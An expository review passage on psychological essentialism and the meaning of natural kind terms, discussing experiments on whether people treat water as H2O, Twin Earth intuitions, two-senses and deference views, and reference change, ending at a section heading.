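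Ahn and colleagues' next point is harder for Strevens to answer. Dodos were slow, trusting and tasty, and hunters killed them all, but nobody thinks that something about being a dodo causes death by hunting in the way that it causes a dodo's shape. Strevens needs to explain why some regularities count as K-laws and others don't, and he wrote that the question was too big for his paper. Ahn and colleagues say that people decide by asking whether the connection is biological. They add that anyone who believes an animal's identity depends on something about its biology believes in an essence, even if they have no view about where the essence is or whether it defines the animal. Because this definition requires so little, part of the dispute is about what to call an "essence".

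A more substantial disagreement is over whether people believe in a single cause. Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which people who learned what caused a set of visible features grouped things by their shared cause, even when this meant separating things that looked alike. In another experiment, by Brooks and Wood, participants learned categories whose members resembled one another without sharing any defining feature. Afterwards, nearly all said that a single feature must have defined each category. Essentialism predicts this sort of belief and K-laws don't, although people in a laboratory may reasonably assume that the experimenter was using a rule. Ahn and colleagues also allow that very young children may start with something like K-laws and come to believe in essences later.

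### Purpose instead of genes

In *Teleological Essentialism*, Rose and Nichols think that people who fill the placeholder do so with a *telos*, Aristotle's word for a thing's purpose or end. Other essentialists say that people sometimes fill it with a scientific property, as when they learn that gold has atomic number 79. Rose and Nichols support their view with the same kinds of stories that other essentialists use, including stories about superficial changes.

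When people imagine a bee that has been altered to look like a spider but still makes honey, most say that it is still a bee. They may think that bees exist to make honey and that this purpose makes something a bee, a view called teleological essentialism. Or they may take the honey as a sign that the insect still has the insides of a bee. The philosopher Eleonore Neufeld objects to teleological essentialism on these grounds, arguing that people use purposes to diagnose a hidden biological essence. Sehrang Joo and Sami Yousif have also questioned whether people are essentialists about purpose.

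A story could separate the two explanations by stating that the insect now has a spider's genes and organs but still makes honey. If people still called it a bee, that would support the explanation based on purpose, provided they accepted that an insect with a spider's insides could make honey. Many readers might instead assume that some of the bee's insides had survived.

Either result would be compatible with the idea of a placeholder, since Gelman and Wellman allowed from the beginning that people might locate an essence in functions, parentage or even a soul. A result in favour of purpose would be a bigger problem for the reply to Strevens, which relies on people having biological ideas about what makes an animal what it is.

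### Lemons and water in ten countries

If people everywhere believed in essences, we would expect them to give similar answers to the same story. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023), in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, measured how often people in ten countries on four continents have essentialist intuitions about what a thing is, using one story about a lemon and one about water. Across this and two further studies, with 1,723 participants in all, the answers differed between cultures and demographic groups, and the researchers could easily change them. Olivola and Machery (2014), in *Is psychological essentialism an inherent feature of human cognition?*, had already reported large differences by culture and education, as well as effects of context that should have been irrelevant. They concluded that the human mind has no built-in tendency to produce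 essentialist intuitions.

This seems to conflict with Gelman's statement that researchers consistently find essentialism about animals all over the world. In studies she cites, adults in western Mongolia and India, Vezo children in Madagascar, and Itzaj Maya children and adults in Mexico all tended to think birth matters more than upbringing, though not all to the same degree. According to Ahn and colleagues, rural Yoruba children in Nigeria responded to stories like Keil's much as North American children did, accepting that artifacts, but not living things, could change kind.

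The two sets of results may be compatible, because participants were asked different questions. Gelman treats the study by Machery and colleagues as being about "definitional" essentialism, which concerns what a thing must have to belong to a category. In the upbringing stories, people already know that Edith is a cow and only have to predict her traits. Someone could be certain that Edith will moo and still call a fruit a lemon because it looks and tastes like one, whatever its genes. Gelman notes a similar gap in young children, who draw sophisticated conclusions from a category name but often go by shape when they have to choose the category themselves. People also have to choose the category in edge cases, so the ten-country results are more relevant there than the upbringing results. However, a lemon and some water are a narrow basis for conclusions about animals, and the Yoruba children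 did have to choose the category.

People also differ over whether categories are natural or conventional, especially categories of people. Marjorie Rhodes and Gelman compared children from urban and rural communities in the United States. In early elementary school, children in both settings were strongly essentialist about gender and weakly essentialist about race. As they got older, only the urban children became less essentialist about gender, and only the rural children became more essentialist about race. The communities also differed in income, education, diversity and politics, any of which might explain the results. In another comparison, essentialism about race increased with age in the United States and decreased in Israel.

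People who agree that kinds have essences may disagree about what the essence is. Menominee children in the United States were more likely than children from three non-Native communities to say that blood carries an animal's or person's biological nature. Two people who disagree about this could classify every ordinary animal the same way but differ on an animal that had all its blood replaced with another species' blood.

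### What a placeholder predicts for an edge case

People who have only a placeholder can still be sure about some edge cases. They don't need to know what makes an animal a raccoon to be confident that hair dye doesn't affect it, so they should firmly say that the dyed animal is still a raccoon. They should be just as firm that a stuffed toy raccoon is not a raccoon, because they are sure that cloth and stuffing don't have the essence, whatever it is.

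People who believe that kinds have hidden essences should be unsure when they can't tell whether a change has reached the essence, as when toxic waste makes Rips's bird insect-like. But they should still think that there is a correct answer and that someone could discover it. Rips (2001), in *Necessity and Natural Categories*, concludes from earlier research that adults do believe there are definite ways to settle whether something belongs to a natural category, even if they don't know what the tests are. In a study Gelman describes, five-year-olds and college students had to work out which of two nearly identical animals was a dog and which was a wolf. Both groups said it would help to check the animals' insides and parentage, although they probably couldn't have said how a dog's insides differ from a wolf's.

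A different kind of uncertainty arises when people know all the facts of the case but don't know which of them is the essence. We can write a person's confidence that the animal is a raccoon as

C = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is how strongly the person believes that a certain property is the essence, the w's add up to 1, and each p is how likely the person thinks it is that the animal has that property. Imagine someone who is 60 percent sure that parentage makes an animal a raccoon and 40 percent sure that genes do. Scientists have replaced all the genes of a raccoon's offspring with a skunk's. The parentage is certainly right and the genes are certainly wrong, so C = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

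This person's ratings would look like those of someone who thinks the animal is a borderline case. But this person would reject the statement that the animal is partly a raccoon, and would want a biologist to say which property matters. Someone who believed only in K-laws would have less reason to expect an answer. They could know which of the causes that make raccoons what they are had survived and which hadn't, and see nothing further to find out.

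This limits what psychological essentialism can explain about how people apply words to new cases. Gelman acknowledges that a placeholder would usually not be enough to determine what a word covers. It can make people confident that "raccoon or skunk?" has an answer without giving them that answer. In a forced choice, they have to rely on whatever clues the story contains. That would help explain why almost all of Hampton's students went by looks and behaviour once the story no longer mentioned offspring.

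Water should be an easier case, because most educated adults have learned that it is H2O. If they regard this as its essence, they can fill the placeholder, and they should be sure that a liquid with a different composition isn't water, even if it looks and tastes like water.

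## Whether ordinary speakers take water to be H2O

The best-known discovery case in philosophy is about water. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is not H2O but has a different chemical composition, which he calls XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well. The question is whether it is water.

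Putnam sets part of the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of. In the passage that *The Pragmatism Reader* reprints, Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth look alike and have the same thoughts and feelings, including their beliefs about what they call "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word nevertheless applied to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, although their scientists would not discover this for about another fifty years. If he is right, what a word applies to doesn't depend only on what is in the speaker's mind. Philosophers call this view semantic externalism.

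The argument works only if XYZ isn't water, and Putnam supports that premise with an intuition. In University of Washington course notes, the lecturer calls this intuition crucial to the argument. Someone could object that "water" on both planets applies to any liquid sufficiently like the one in the local rivers, so both Oscars could correctly call either liquid water. But according to Tobia, Newman and Knobe in *Water is and is not H2O*, philosophers have usually said that XYZ is not water, and researchers on concepts have treated it as a fact that ordinary people agree, which their theories had to explain.

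Putnam's theory doesn't require speakers to believe that water is H2O, since Oscar had never heard of H2O. They only need to use the word for whatever the liquid around them really is. But people today who regard H2O as the essence of water should also use it to decide which everyday liquids are water, and psychologists can test this with kitchen liquids. Using familiar liquids avoids a problem that Devitt and Porter see in experiments with fantastical stories or unfamiliar words (*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, 2021). Participants in those experiments contradict one another and themselves, which Devitt and Porter take as a sign that the participants aren't competent with the word.

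### Tea and salt water

In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) ran four experiments with 159 undergraduates to test the idea that people call a liquid "water" mainly because it contains H2O. She needed lists of liquids that people call water and similar liquids that they don't.

In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) later followed her procedure in Italy. They began with a guessing game. One group had two minutes to guess what type of water an opponent had in mind, with the hint that it was not tap water or ocean water. Another group had to guess something very similar to water, other than vodka or lemonade, that people don't call "water". New participants then said whether each supposed water was truly an example of water, and rated how similar each non-water was to water. The researchers kept the better examples and added others from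 Malt's lists, conversations, newspapers, television and shop shelves.

Students in Malt's study estimated what percentage of each liquid was H2O. They generally thought that the waters contained more H2O than the non-waters, but the estimates for the two groups overlapped a good deal. On average, they estimated that tea, a non-water, was 91 percent H2O and that salt water was 83 percent.

If people called only pure H2O "water", the students should have put all the waters close to 100 percent, but they put most of them at 89 percent or less. People might instead require only that H2O be the main ingredient. But the students thought this was true of most of the non-waters too. The most lenient version of the idea is that there is some cutoff, t, such that people call a liquid water whenever

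h ≥ t

where h is the percentage of H2O they think it contains. For salt water to count as water, t can be at most 83. For tea not to count, t must be above 91. No number meets both conditions. It doesn't help to suppose that each student had a different cutoff, because if they had all put every water above every non-water, the averages would be in that order too.

This shows that the amount of H2O can't be the only criterion, but to be water, a liquid may still need both some H2O and another feature, such as coming from a river or a tap. All ordinary water contains H2O and Putnam's XYZ contains none, so a person could answer exactly as Malt's students did and still agree with Putnam that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water.

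The other experiments looked for what might matter besides H2O content. Students rated how typical each water was, how central it was to human life and how often they came across it. Waters estimated to contain more H2O tended to be rated more typical, but typicality was more closely related to how central a water was to human life. Students also rated how similar the waters were to one another. These ratings separated dirty waters from domestic ones and indoor waters from outdoor ones, and Malt concluded that a liquid's use, location and source may also influence whether people consider it water.

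Finally, students judged whether sentences of the form "X is a type of water" or "X is only partly water" were acceptable. They accepted the first form for the waters and the second for the non-waters, but not the other way around. They also agreed that the non-waters were mostly, but not entirely, water. Malt suggested that "water" may have a strict sense reserved for H2O and a looser, more common one that covers mixtures.

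### A better name for tea

The linguist Barbara Abbott replied in 1997 that people may call a drink "tea" and still think it is water. On her view, tea is water with something added, and we call it "tea" because that name is more informative. Similarly, we usually call a poodle a poodle or a dog, although we know it is an animal.

This fits Malt's two lists well. Tea, cola, sweat and tears have names of their own, while swamp water and pond water don't. The Italian guessing game also gives some support. When 15 participants had to name things that are similar to water but not called "water", six named the sea, five rain and five ice. They can hardly have believed that rain isn't water, so having another name was evidently enough for them to list it. Names also led some people to include something that isn't water. Four of the 17 participants asked for types of water listed white spirit, a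 paint thinner whose Italian name, *acquaragia*, contains the word for water.

But Abbott's account has more trouble explaining which sentences people accept. If "tea" were just a more informative name for some water, "tea is a type of water" should be as acceptable as "a poodle is a type of dog". Malt's students mostly rejected such sentences. They thought tears contained more H2O than pond water but were less willing to call tears a type of water. Abbott could reply that putting tea leaves in water doesn't produce a new *type* of water, even though what is in the cup is still water. Researchers could test this by asking whether someone who has drunk nothing but tea all day has drunk any water.

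Miller (2007) explains in *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data* that Abbott also thought Malt's students were applying low standards of precision. Abbott predicted that if someone demanded a more precise answer about Sprite, the students would agree that it is water. Paul Bloom and Michael Strevens both doubted this, and Miller objects that Abbott can't simply assume it.

Abbott also suggested that "water" is vague, with no exact limit on impurities. Miller thinks an essentialist can't say this, because an essence is supposed to determine exactly what the word applies to. This seems too strict, since being tall depends only on height, yet nobody can say exactly where tallness begins. The bigger problem is that people called salt water "water" but not tea, which they thought contained more H2O. A vague cutoff can't explain that, because anything with more H2O than salt water should also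 count as water, just as anyone taller than a tall man is tall.

In 1999 Abbott added that an impurity stops a liquid from being water only if it is important enough to make the liquid a different kind of thing. This explains why tea isn't water, since tea without the tea leaves would not be tea. But which impurities are important seems to depend on what people want the liquid for, and that brings Abbott's view close to Malt's conclusion.

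People may nevertheless believe that something definite makes a liquid water. Miller describes a 2002 study in which Charles Kalish asked people how clear-cut the conditions were for belonging to various categories. Participants placed "water" near the well-defined categories and "mouse" near the fuzzy ones. A person can be confident that there is a rule for water without sorting liquids by how much H2O they contain.

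### What the formula leaves out

Even people who classified water by composition alone would have to decide which compositions count. In *Water is not H2O*, a philosophical paper with the same title as Malt's, Weisberg questions the assumption that the ordinary kind "water" corresponds neatly to a chemical kind containing all and only H2O molecules. Externalists rely on this correspondence when they say that chemists can discover what "water" applies to.

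Liquid water isn't simply a collection of H2O molecules. According to London South Bank University's *Liquid water*, hydrogen atoms move between molecules so often that a molecule's three atoms stay together for only about a millisecond on average, even when the exchange is slowest. A glass of water also contains some charged fragments and some molecules with heavier forms of hydrogen or oxygen.

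An externalist can reasonably reply that "H2O" is shorthand for the liquid that these molecules and fragments form together. This covers a glass of pure water, but it doesn't settle how much of a heavy form of hydrogen, or of a dissolved mineral, a liquid can contain before it stops being water. Chemists can measure these amounts accurately, but the measurements alone don't determine which differences matter for the everyday word.

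### Between water and not water

In *Reports from Twin Earth*, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019) reported three experiments, using cases like Putnam's, on what determines whether ordinary speakers apply a natural kind term to a new sample. Speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. Their judgments were also graded, in proportion to how similar the new sample was to familiar, standard ones.

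A simple formula, which is not theirs, illustrates why this is awkward for both sides. Suppose that people's willingness to call a liquid water is

J = wA + (1 − w)D

where A is how well its appearance matches ordinary water, D is how well its deep structure matches, and w is the weight people give to appearance. All of these run from 0 to 1. For XYZ, A is 1 and D is 0, so J equals w. An externalist who thinks that only deep structure matters expects w to be 0, and someone who thinks that only appearance matters expects it to be 1. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä's results suggest something in between.

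Graded judgments are also surprising if people believe natural kinds have sharp boundaries, as essentialists say they do. But an in-between average could hide a split like the one among Hampton's students. Or the same people may think XYZ is water in one sense and not in another, which is how Tobia and colleagues interpret their findings.

### Chemists and laypeople in Italy

Malt acknowledged that people who work with chemicals might think about water differently from her students. Mazzuca and colleagues tested this by running versions of her four experiments, and a fifth of their own, with Italian chemists and laypeople. They preregistered the study, meaning they published their plans before they had the results.

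The first main experiment asked participants to estimate the percentage of H2O in different liquids. Among laypeople, 23 judged the waters and another 22 judged the non-waters. Among chemists, a separate group of 23 judged each list. The table shows the average across all liquids in a list, with the lowest and highest averages for a single liquid in brackets.

| | Liquids called water | Liquids not called water |
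|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 68.7% (46.1–82.4) | 50.6% (26.4–81.9) |
| Chemists | 96.1% (84.7–99.5) | 67.8% (6.3–96.0) |

The researchers expected chemists to put most non-waters below 50 percent or close to their true values. The true average was 75.5 percent, and chemists' estimates correlated more strongly with the true values (r = .88) than laypeople's did (r = .65). But the two groups did not differ reliably in the gap between waters and non-waters.

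The laypeople's estimates of the H2O in waters are low, implying that almost a third of the average water is something else. It is more likely that many of them had only a vague idea of what the percentage meant than that they believed this and still called it water. This is a reason for caution about using lay estimates against essentialism, since a person can think that H2O is what makes something water without knowing how much of it a pond contains.

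Chemists know what the percentage means, though, and their estimates for the two lists also overlapped. They put at least one non-water at 96 percent and at least one water below 85. So the argument against a simple cutoff doesn't depend on laypeople's ignorance of chemistry. A remaining weakness is that each participant saw only one list. Someone who estimates only non-waters may give the most watery of them a very high number just because it tops that list.

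In the second experiment, 26 laypeople and 26 chemists rated how typical each water was. Separate groups of 20 laypeople and 20 chemists rated its importance to human life, and two more groups of the same size rated how often they came across it. Waters rated more typical were also rated more important, both by laypeople (r = .87) and by chemists (r = .80). Laypeople's typicality ratings had practically no relation to estimated H2O content, whereas Malt had found some relation. (The paper prints r = −.31, but its t value implies about −.03.) For chemists, the correlation was .24, which was not statistically significant.

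However, adding the H2O estimates to importance slightly improved the prediction of chemists' typicality ratings, from 65 to 67 percent of the variation (p = .045). For laypeople it made no significant difference (76 to 77 percent). This is very weak evidence that the groups differ. But the chemists' H2O estimates couldn't have predicted much, because they thought nearly all the waters were almost pure and so their estimates hardly varied.

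The third, exploratory experiment asked 20 laypeople and 20 chemists to compare 20 waters in all 190 possible pairs. The two groups' ratings were closely correlated (r = .84). In both, muddy, pond and puddle water tended to cluster together, and tap and mineral water fell in a cluster of everyday waters. Swimming pool water, salt water and sulfuric water formed their own cluster only in the chemists' ratings. The researchers suggest that the chemists noticed the chlorine, sodium chloride and sulfur. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the clusters.

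### Stricter about "partly", not about "type"

The fourth experiment gives the best evidence that training matters. In its first part, 48 laypeople and 62 chemists judged Malt's sentences about six waters and six non-waters, mixed with unrelated ones such as "oat milk is a type of milk". The two groups were about equally likely to accept that the waters were types of water. But chemists were more likely than laypeople to accept that a liquid was "only partly water", whether the liquid was a non-water (p = .0002) or a water (p = .006). In the second part, with 46 laypeople and 49 chemists, chemists were also more likely to accept that liquids were "mostly, but not entirely water" (p = .001).

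In the first experiment, chemists thought that the waters were 96 percent H2O on average, and laypeople thought they were 69 percent. Yet the chemists were readier to say that the waters were only partly water. The difference therefore probably comes from a stricter standard for "water" in these sentences, rather than from any greater knowledge of the other things in pond water. Perhaps the word "partly" makes a chemist think of composition, and "water" then means H2O.

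The fifth experiment used ratings from everyone in the study, 276 laypeople and 277 chemists, of how abstract "water" and "H2O" are. Laypeople rated "H2O" as more abstract than "water", while chemists rated them about the same. Mazzuca and colleagues argue that if the two words referred to the same thing, everyone should find them equally abstract. This doesn't follow, because many people would probably find "sodium chloride" more abstract than "table salt" even though they know the two are the same. The ratings do suggest, unsurprisingly, that "H2O" is a more familiar, everyday term for chemists than for laypeople.

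The chemists also had more education on average, which may account for some of the difference, since more educated people in the ten-country study gave more essentialist answers about a liquid like Putnam's. The researchers say a better test would compare chemists with highly educated people from other fields.

Chemists and laypeople share a concept of water if sharing a concept means agreeing about ordinary cases. They accept much the same liquids as types of water and largely agree about which ones are alike. But they disagree about when a liquid is only partly water, so they may not share a concept if that requires applying the same standard. The difference rarely matters in daily life because tap water is almost entirely H2O, so it counts as water whether the standard is based on use or composition.

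Two people can therefore agree about every glass of water they have ever seen and still disagree about XYZ. Mazzuca and colleagues did not ask about XYZ, so their experiments don't show what chemists would say about it. Devitt and Porter suggest that chemists regularly use "water" for a deeper chemical kind at work and for anything with the familiar superficial properties when they talk to other people. If so, the same chemist might give different answers in the laboratory and at dinner, and laypeople who mean to leave such questions to chemists may need to know which answer to follow.

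## One sense of "water", two senses, or deference to science

Researchers have three main explanations for why people give mixed verdicts on whether XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, is water. Their disagreement is much like one we could have about a chemist who calls a liquid "water" at dinner but denies that it is water in the laboratory. She may be using the word in two senses, or the word may have only one sense and she may be speaking loosely at dinner.

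On the two-senses view, "water" has one sense that covers anything with the right superficial properties and another that covers only liquids with the right deep structure. XYZ is water in the first sense but not the second. People who notice both senses should be willing to say both that XYZ is water and that it isn't, and people who have to choose should follow whichever sense the context brings to mind.

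On the deep-structure view, "water" has one sense and applies to whatever shares the deep structure of the liquid we have been calling "water". Looks and taste are only clues to that structure. If this view is right, people who understand the story and the question should mostly say that XYZ isn't water, and their answers shouldn't depend on why anyone wants to know.

On the deference view, ordinary speakers use "water" with the intention that scientists settle what it applies to. If so, people who know the scientists' verdict should repeat it, and they should change their answer when the scientists change theirs.

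### Water, gold and tigers

In an unpublished study from 2018, Corcoran asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "The liquid is water". The average answer was near the middle of the scale, but many answers were near one end or the other. Tobia and colleagues suspected that people held a more complicated opinion than they could express on a single scale. Earlier research had found that people think someone who paints only for money is an artist in one sense but not in another, and Tobia and colleagues expected people to think about natural kinds in a similar way.

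Tobia and colleagues used Corcoran's stories word for word, so they couldn't have written them to suit their own hypothesis. In the water story, astronauts drink from the lakes of another planet, and the liquid tastes like water and quenches their thirst. Chemists then find that it contains only single elements, no compounds. In the gold story, a metal from an asteroid passes every test for gold but has the wrong atomic structure. In the tiger story, explorers find animals that are just like tigers inside and out, but their genes show that they are less closely related to known tigers than lions are. Tobia and colleagues added control stories in which the liquid, metal or animals also looked and behaved quite differently from the familiar kind.

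Each of 600 online participants read one story. They could answer that the liquid was water, that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was water but ultimately also a sense in which it was "not truly water at all". The table gives the percentages for the 391 people who correctly answered two questions about the facts of their story.

| Story | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
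|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Gold, same appearance | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Tigers, same appearance | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Water, different appearance | 15 | 4 | 81 |
| Gold, different appearance | 19 | 11 | 69 |
| Tigers, different appearance | 25 | 0 | 75 |

Only about a quarter of people gave the flat "no" that philosophers expected for water. The percentages are rough, since 134 people answered about water in the two versions combined. But the difference between the lookalikes and the controls was large for all three kinds, and it remained when the researchers included people who got the factual questions wrong.

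In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the long answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For the lookalikes, the average was 4.73 for the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the claim that there is a sense in which it doesn't.

These averages can't come just from two groups with opposite opinions. If everyone thought the liquid either simply is or simply isn't water, and so treated the two claims as opposites, each person's two ratings would add up to 8, and so would the averages. The actual averages add up to 9.12, so at least some people must have partly accepted both claims.

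However, people often lean towards agreeing with whatever they read. In the control stories, where the thing neither looked like the familiar kind nor had its deep structure, the average ratings were 2.92 and 5.48, a total of 8.40. The total for the lookalikes was only about 0.7 of a point higher. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that strong agreement with both claims would have been better evidence for two senses than the moderate agreement they found.

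### A backyard pool and a laboratory sample

If "water" has two senses, a change of context should change which one people use. Tobia and colleagues tested this with another 456 people, who rated the plain statement "The liquid from Twin Earth is water" or its equivalent for gold or tigers. Some read that a town forbids residents to create a pool of water in their yards without approval, and that one of the astronauts has filled a pool with the liquid. Others read that a university requires chemistry instructors to give students a sample of water, and that the astronaut has handed out the same liquid in class. A third group read only that there was a controversy about whether the liquid was water.

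People were more willing to agree that the liquid was water when they read about the town than when they read about the university. The group given no context fell in between. The pattern was similar for gold and tigers. But context accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings.

A child could drown in a pool of XYZ, so a town that regulates pools of water would presumably want its rule to cover this one too. Some participants may have agreed that the liquid was water because they thought the rule should apply, without having any particular sense of "water" in mind.

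Two further experiments used a more realistic example. A laboratory alters the genes of salmon so that they grow all year. The fish look and taste like other salmon, but the laboratory reports that they no longer belong to the same scientific category. The participants were 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish salmon when a market seller had failed to collect a local tax on salmon than when a fish-science instructor needed a salmon sample for a class. The students spent longer on the survey, but the two groups didn't differ reliably, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

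But context can also change people's answers when a word has only one sense. In the formula from the previous section, people's willingness to call XYZ water equals w, the weight they give to appearance, so their answers will shift if w is higher at the swimming pool than in the laboratory. Tobia and colleagues make the same point with the word "healthy". Low sugar and plenty of vitamins both count towards being healthy, so orange juice might be healthy in one conversation and not in another. We wouldn't conclude that "healthy" has one sense for sugar and another for vitamins.

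### Robot cats and the catoblepas

Tobia and colleagues compare "water" to "book", which can mean the bound pages or the work printed on them. "Paper" and "composition" have similar pairs of senses, so someone who knows the pattern can work out one sense from the other. If natural kind terms follow a pattern of their own, "water", "gold" and "tiger" would each have one sense for the familiar appearance and another for whatever usually causes it.

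The idea of two senses is older than these experiments. Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, traces it to a 1996 study by Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton, whose results suggested that natural kind terms might be ambiguous. He explains the two senses using Putnam's example of discovering that all cats are robots. In one sense, "cat" applies to the things we call cats, whatever they really are, so cats exist and have always been robots. In the other, "cat" applies only to what fits our beliefs about cats, including the belief that they are mammals, so cats never existed. Jylkkä argues that the 1996 study had experimental and theoretical flaws and didn't properly test whether deep structure determines what these words apply to.

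This second sense differs slightly from the everyday sense of "water". A robot cat looks and behaves like a cat, so it fits the superficial description, but it doesn't fit the belief that cats are mammals. So researchers who agree that natural kind terms have two senses may still disagree about what those senses are.

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that, depending on the conversation, a natural kind term applies either to whatever fits a description or to whatever the history of its use connects it to. One example in this debate is "catoblepas", the name of a monster that may have originated in reports about gnus. "Catoblepas exist" is false if the word applies only to what fits the description of the monster, but it may be true if the word applies to the animals behind the reports.

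According to *Fake gnus!* (2021), the experiments do not support this kind of ambiguity, and the standard arguments against description theories count equally against a theory on which only some uses are descriptive. Jylkkä gives a simple example of such an argument. Gold heated into a gas is no longer yellow, shiny or malleable, but it is still gold. A defender of two senses would have to say that in one sense it has stopped being gold, which sounds odd.

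*Fake gnus!* also cites a test for ambiguity from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If no language has separate words for the supposed senses of a term, the term probably has just one sense. We would expect other languages to have separate words for the two meanings of "bank", for example. The test works well for unrelated meanings like these but is less decisive for senses as close as those of "book", because the same connection could lead speakers of many languages to use one word for both.

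### Is there a sense in which a toy duck is a duck?

People may have chosen Tobia and colleagues' long answer partly because of its wording. Almost any claim is hard to deny if it says only that there is "a sense in which" something is true. There is a sense in which a toy duck is a duck, but few people would conclude that toy ducks are literally ducks. In the control stories, 15 to 25 percent of people chose the long answer about things that had neither the look nor the deep structure of the familiar kind. People probably accept the phrase even more readily when the thing resembles the familiar kind, but the controls can't measure this because the things in them lack that resemblance.

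The long answer also gives more weight to its second half. It grants that the liquid is water in one sense, but then appeals to what it "really means to be water" and ends with a denial. In total, 79 percent of people chose either this answer or a flat "no", both of which end by denying, in at least some sense, that the liquid is truly water. The figure is 94 percent for gold and 79 percent for tigers. Someone who accepts the deep-structure view but wants to acknowledge how similar the two liquids are might well choose the long answer.

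Tobia and colleagues reply that people accept similar wording about a mother who looks after her children only to seem caring. People agree that she is a mother in one sense but ultimately not a mother in another, and they surely don't mean that she is only figuratively a mother. This shows that the wording can express two literal senses, but not that everyone uses it that way about water.

The researchers also mention a man who is 5 feet 11. He might naturally be described as "in a sense tall and in a sense not", even though "tall" has only one relevant sense and he is a borderline case. They suggest testing whether people accept that description. This would be a useful control, and so would a test with toy ducks.

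Haukioja, Toorman, Baggio and Jylkkä tested the two-senses view again in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023). They told 600 people online about newly discovered samples that looked exactly like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure. They used three types of question set, so their conclusion depends less on any one wording. The answers didn't confirm the predictions of the two-senses view and were consistent with deep structure being the only criterion for belonging to the kind.

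This is the strongest direct evidence against the view that "water" has two senses, but it doesn't prove that only deep structure matters. Haukioja and Jylkkä's earlier experiments with Nyquist suggested that appearance matters too. The two sets of results can't both fully describe how people classify these samples unless the form of the question makes a considerable difference.

Jylkkä's theory explains why someone could feel drawn to calling XYZ "water" even if the word has one sense. He thinks that a natural kind concept has a core, which determines what belongs to the kind, and a separate procedure for recognizing members quickly, which usually relies on looks. XYZ may feel like water because it triggers the recognition procedure, even for someone who thinks that only the core determines what is water. Similarly, people rate 4 as a more typical even number than 106, although both are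 equally even.

### Forty years on Twin Earth

Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, found much more agreement that XYZ isn't water. In their story, people from Earth arrive on Twin Earth in 1750, when nobody knows the chemical structure of either liquid. One of them, Mary, points to a pond and says there is water in it. Participants judged whether her statement was literally true or false.

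The story then moves forward forty years. In one version, the group have settled on the planet and every day drink XYZ, wash in it and call it "water". In the other, they fall asleep soon after arriving and sleep through all forty years. Mary then points to the same pond and repeats her statement. A second experiment used a white crystal that people mistake for salt. Each experiment had 200 participants, all native English speakers. The table gives percentages.

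| Story | True on arrival | True forty years later | False on arrival but true later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, group asleep | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Water, group uses it daily | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Salt, group asleep | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Salt, group uses it daily | 19 | 53 | 47 |

The answers about Mary's arrival are hard to explain if "water" has an everyday sense that covers XYZ. We normally interpret an ambiguous remark in the way that makes sense for the speaker. When someone fishing says she is sitting on the bank, we take her to mean the riverbank. Mary is exploring a strange planet and has no interest in chemistry, so the everyday sense should come to mind easily and make her statement true. But about 85 percent of participants said it was false.

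However, Koch and Wiegmann had first trained these participants with practice questions. They did this because some people in pilot studies had called a statement true just because the speaker believed it, or had judged it as if someone were saying it on Earth today. In one practice question, Laura tells a friend that tomatoes are on special offer, not knowing that the offer has just ended. In another, a servant in 1612 calls sliced tomatoes and onions a "salad", when the word covered only green leaves. About a quarter of people failed the practice and didn't go on to the experiment.

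Koch and Wiegmann suspect that misunderstandings of this kind explain why some earlier studies found fewer people who thought deep structure mattered. They may be right, but the correct answer to both practice questions was "false", so participants may have learned to expect a sincere statement to be false because of something the speaker didn't know. The philosopher Genoveva Martí notes that experimental philosophers generally aim to collect initial responses, not heavily considered ones. Training changes what a survey measures, so the 85 percent can't simply replace the lower figures from other studies.

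Participants also agreed less when the question was about words. Between 26 and 39 percent said that the statement on arrival was false but that the speaker's word referred to XYZ, or to both XYZ and the familiar substance. Koch and Wiegmann think some of them answered as if asked what the speaker meant to talk about, because the training had covered truth but not reference. The difference between what a word refers to and what a speaker means to talk about could also explain some of the mixed verdicts in other studies. Mary can draw attention to the liquid in the pond by calling it "water", whether or not it is water.

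The change over forty years bears on a dispute among philosophers who agree that a word's connections with the world help determine what it applies to. According to Kripke, once a word has a reference, later speakers preserve it as long as they don't intend to use the word differently. Gareth Evans objected that reference can change by accident. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but enough people mistakenly used it for the island that it became the island's name. Evans and Michael Devitt hold that a word refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it. After forty years on Twin Earth, much of what the settlers believe about "water" comes from XYZ.

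A third of participants thought Mary's statement had become true after daily use, compared with 2 percent when she had been asleep. Koch and Wiegmann then repeated the salt story and asked people who still said "false" after forty years what would happen if the settlers stayed much longer. Of these, 28 percent said the statement would eventually become true. The researchers calculated that 61 percent of the answers then fitted Evans and Devitt's account and 39 percent Kripke's.

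The practice questions may have contributed to this result, because participants learned from them that "salad" and "meat" had changed meaning over the centuries. But participants who read about the sleeping group learned the same thing, so the practice questions alone can't explain the difference.

If Evans and Devitt are right, the deep-structure view's answer about XYZ can change over time. The word "water" applies to whatever has the same deep structure as *our* samples, and a new liquid can become one of our samples if people use it for long enough. Mary may be wrong to call the liquid in the pond "water" when she arrives, even though her great-grandchildren will be right to call it that.

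### Leaving it to the experts

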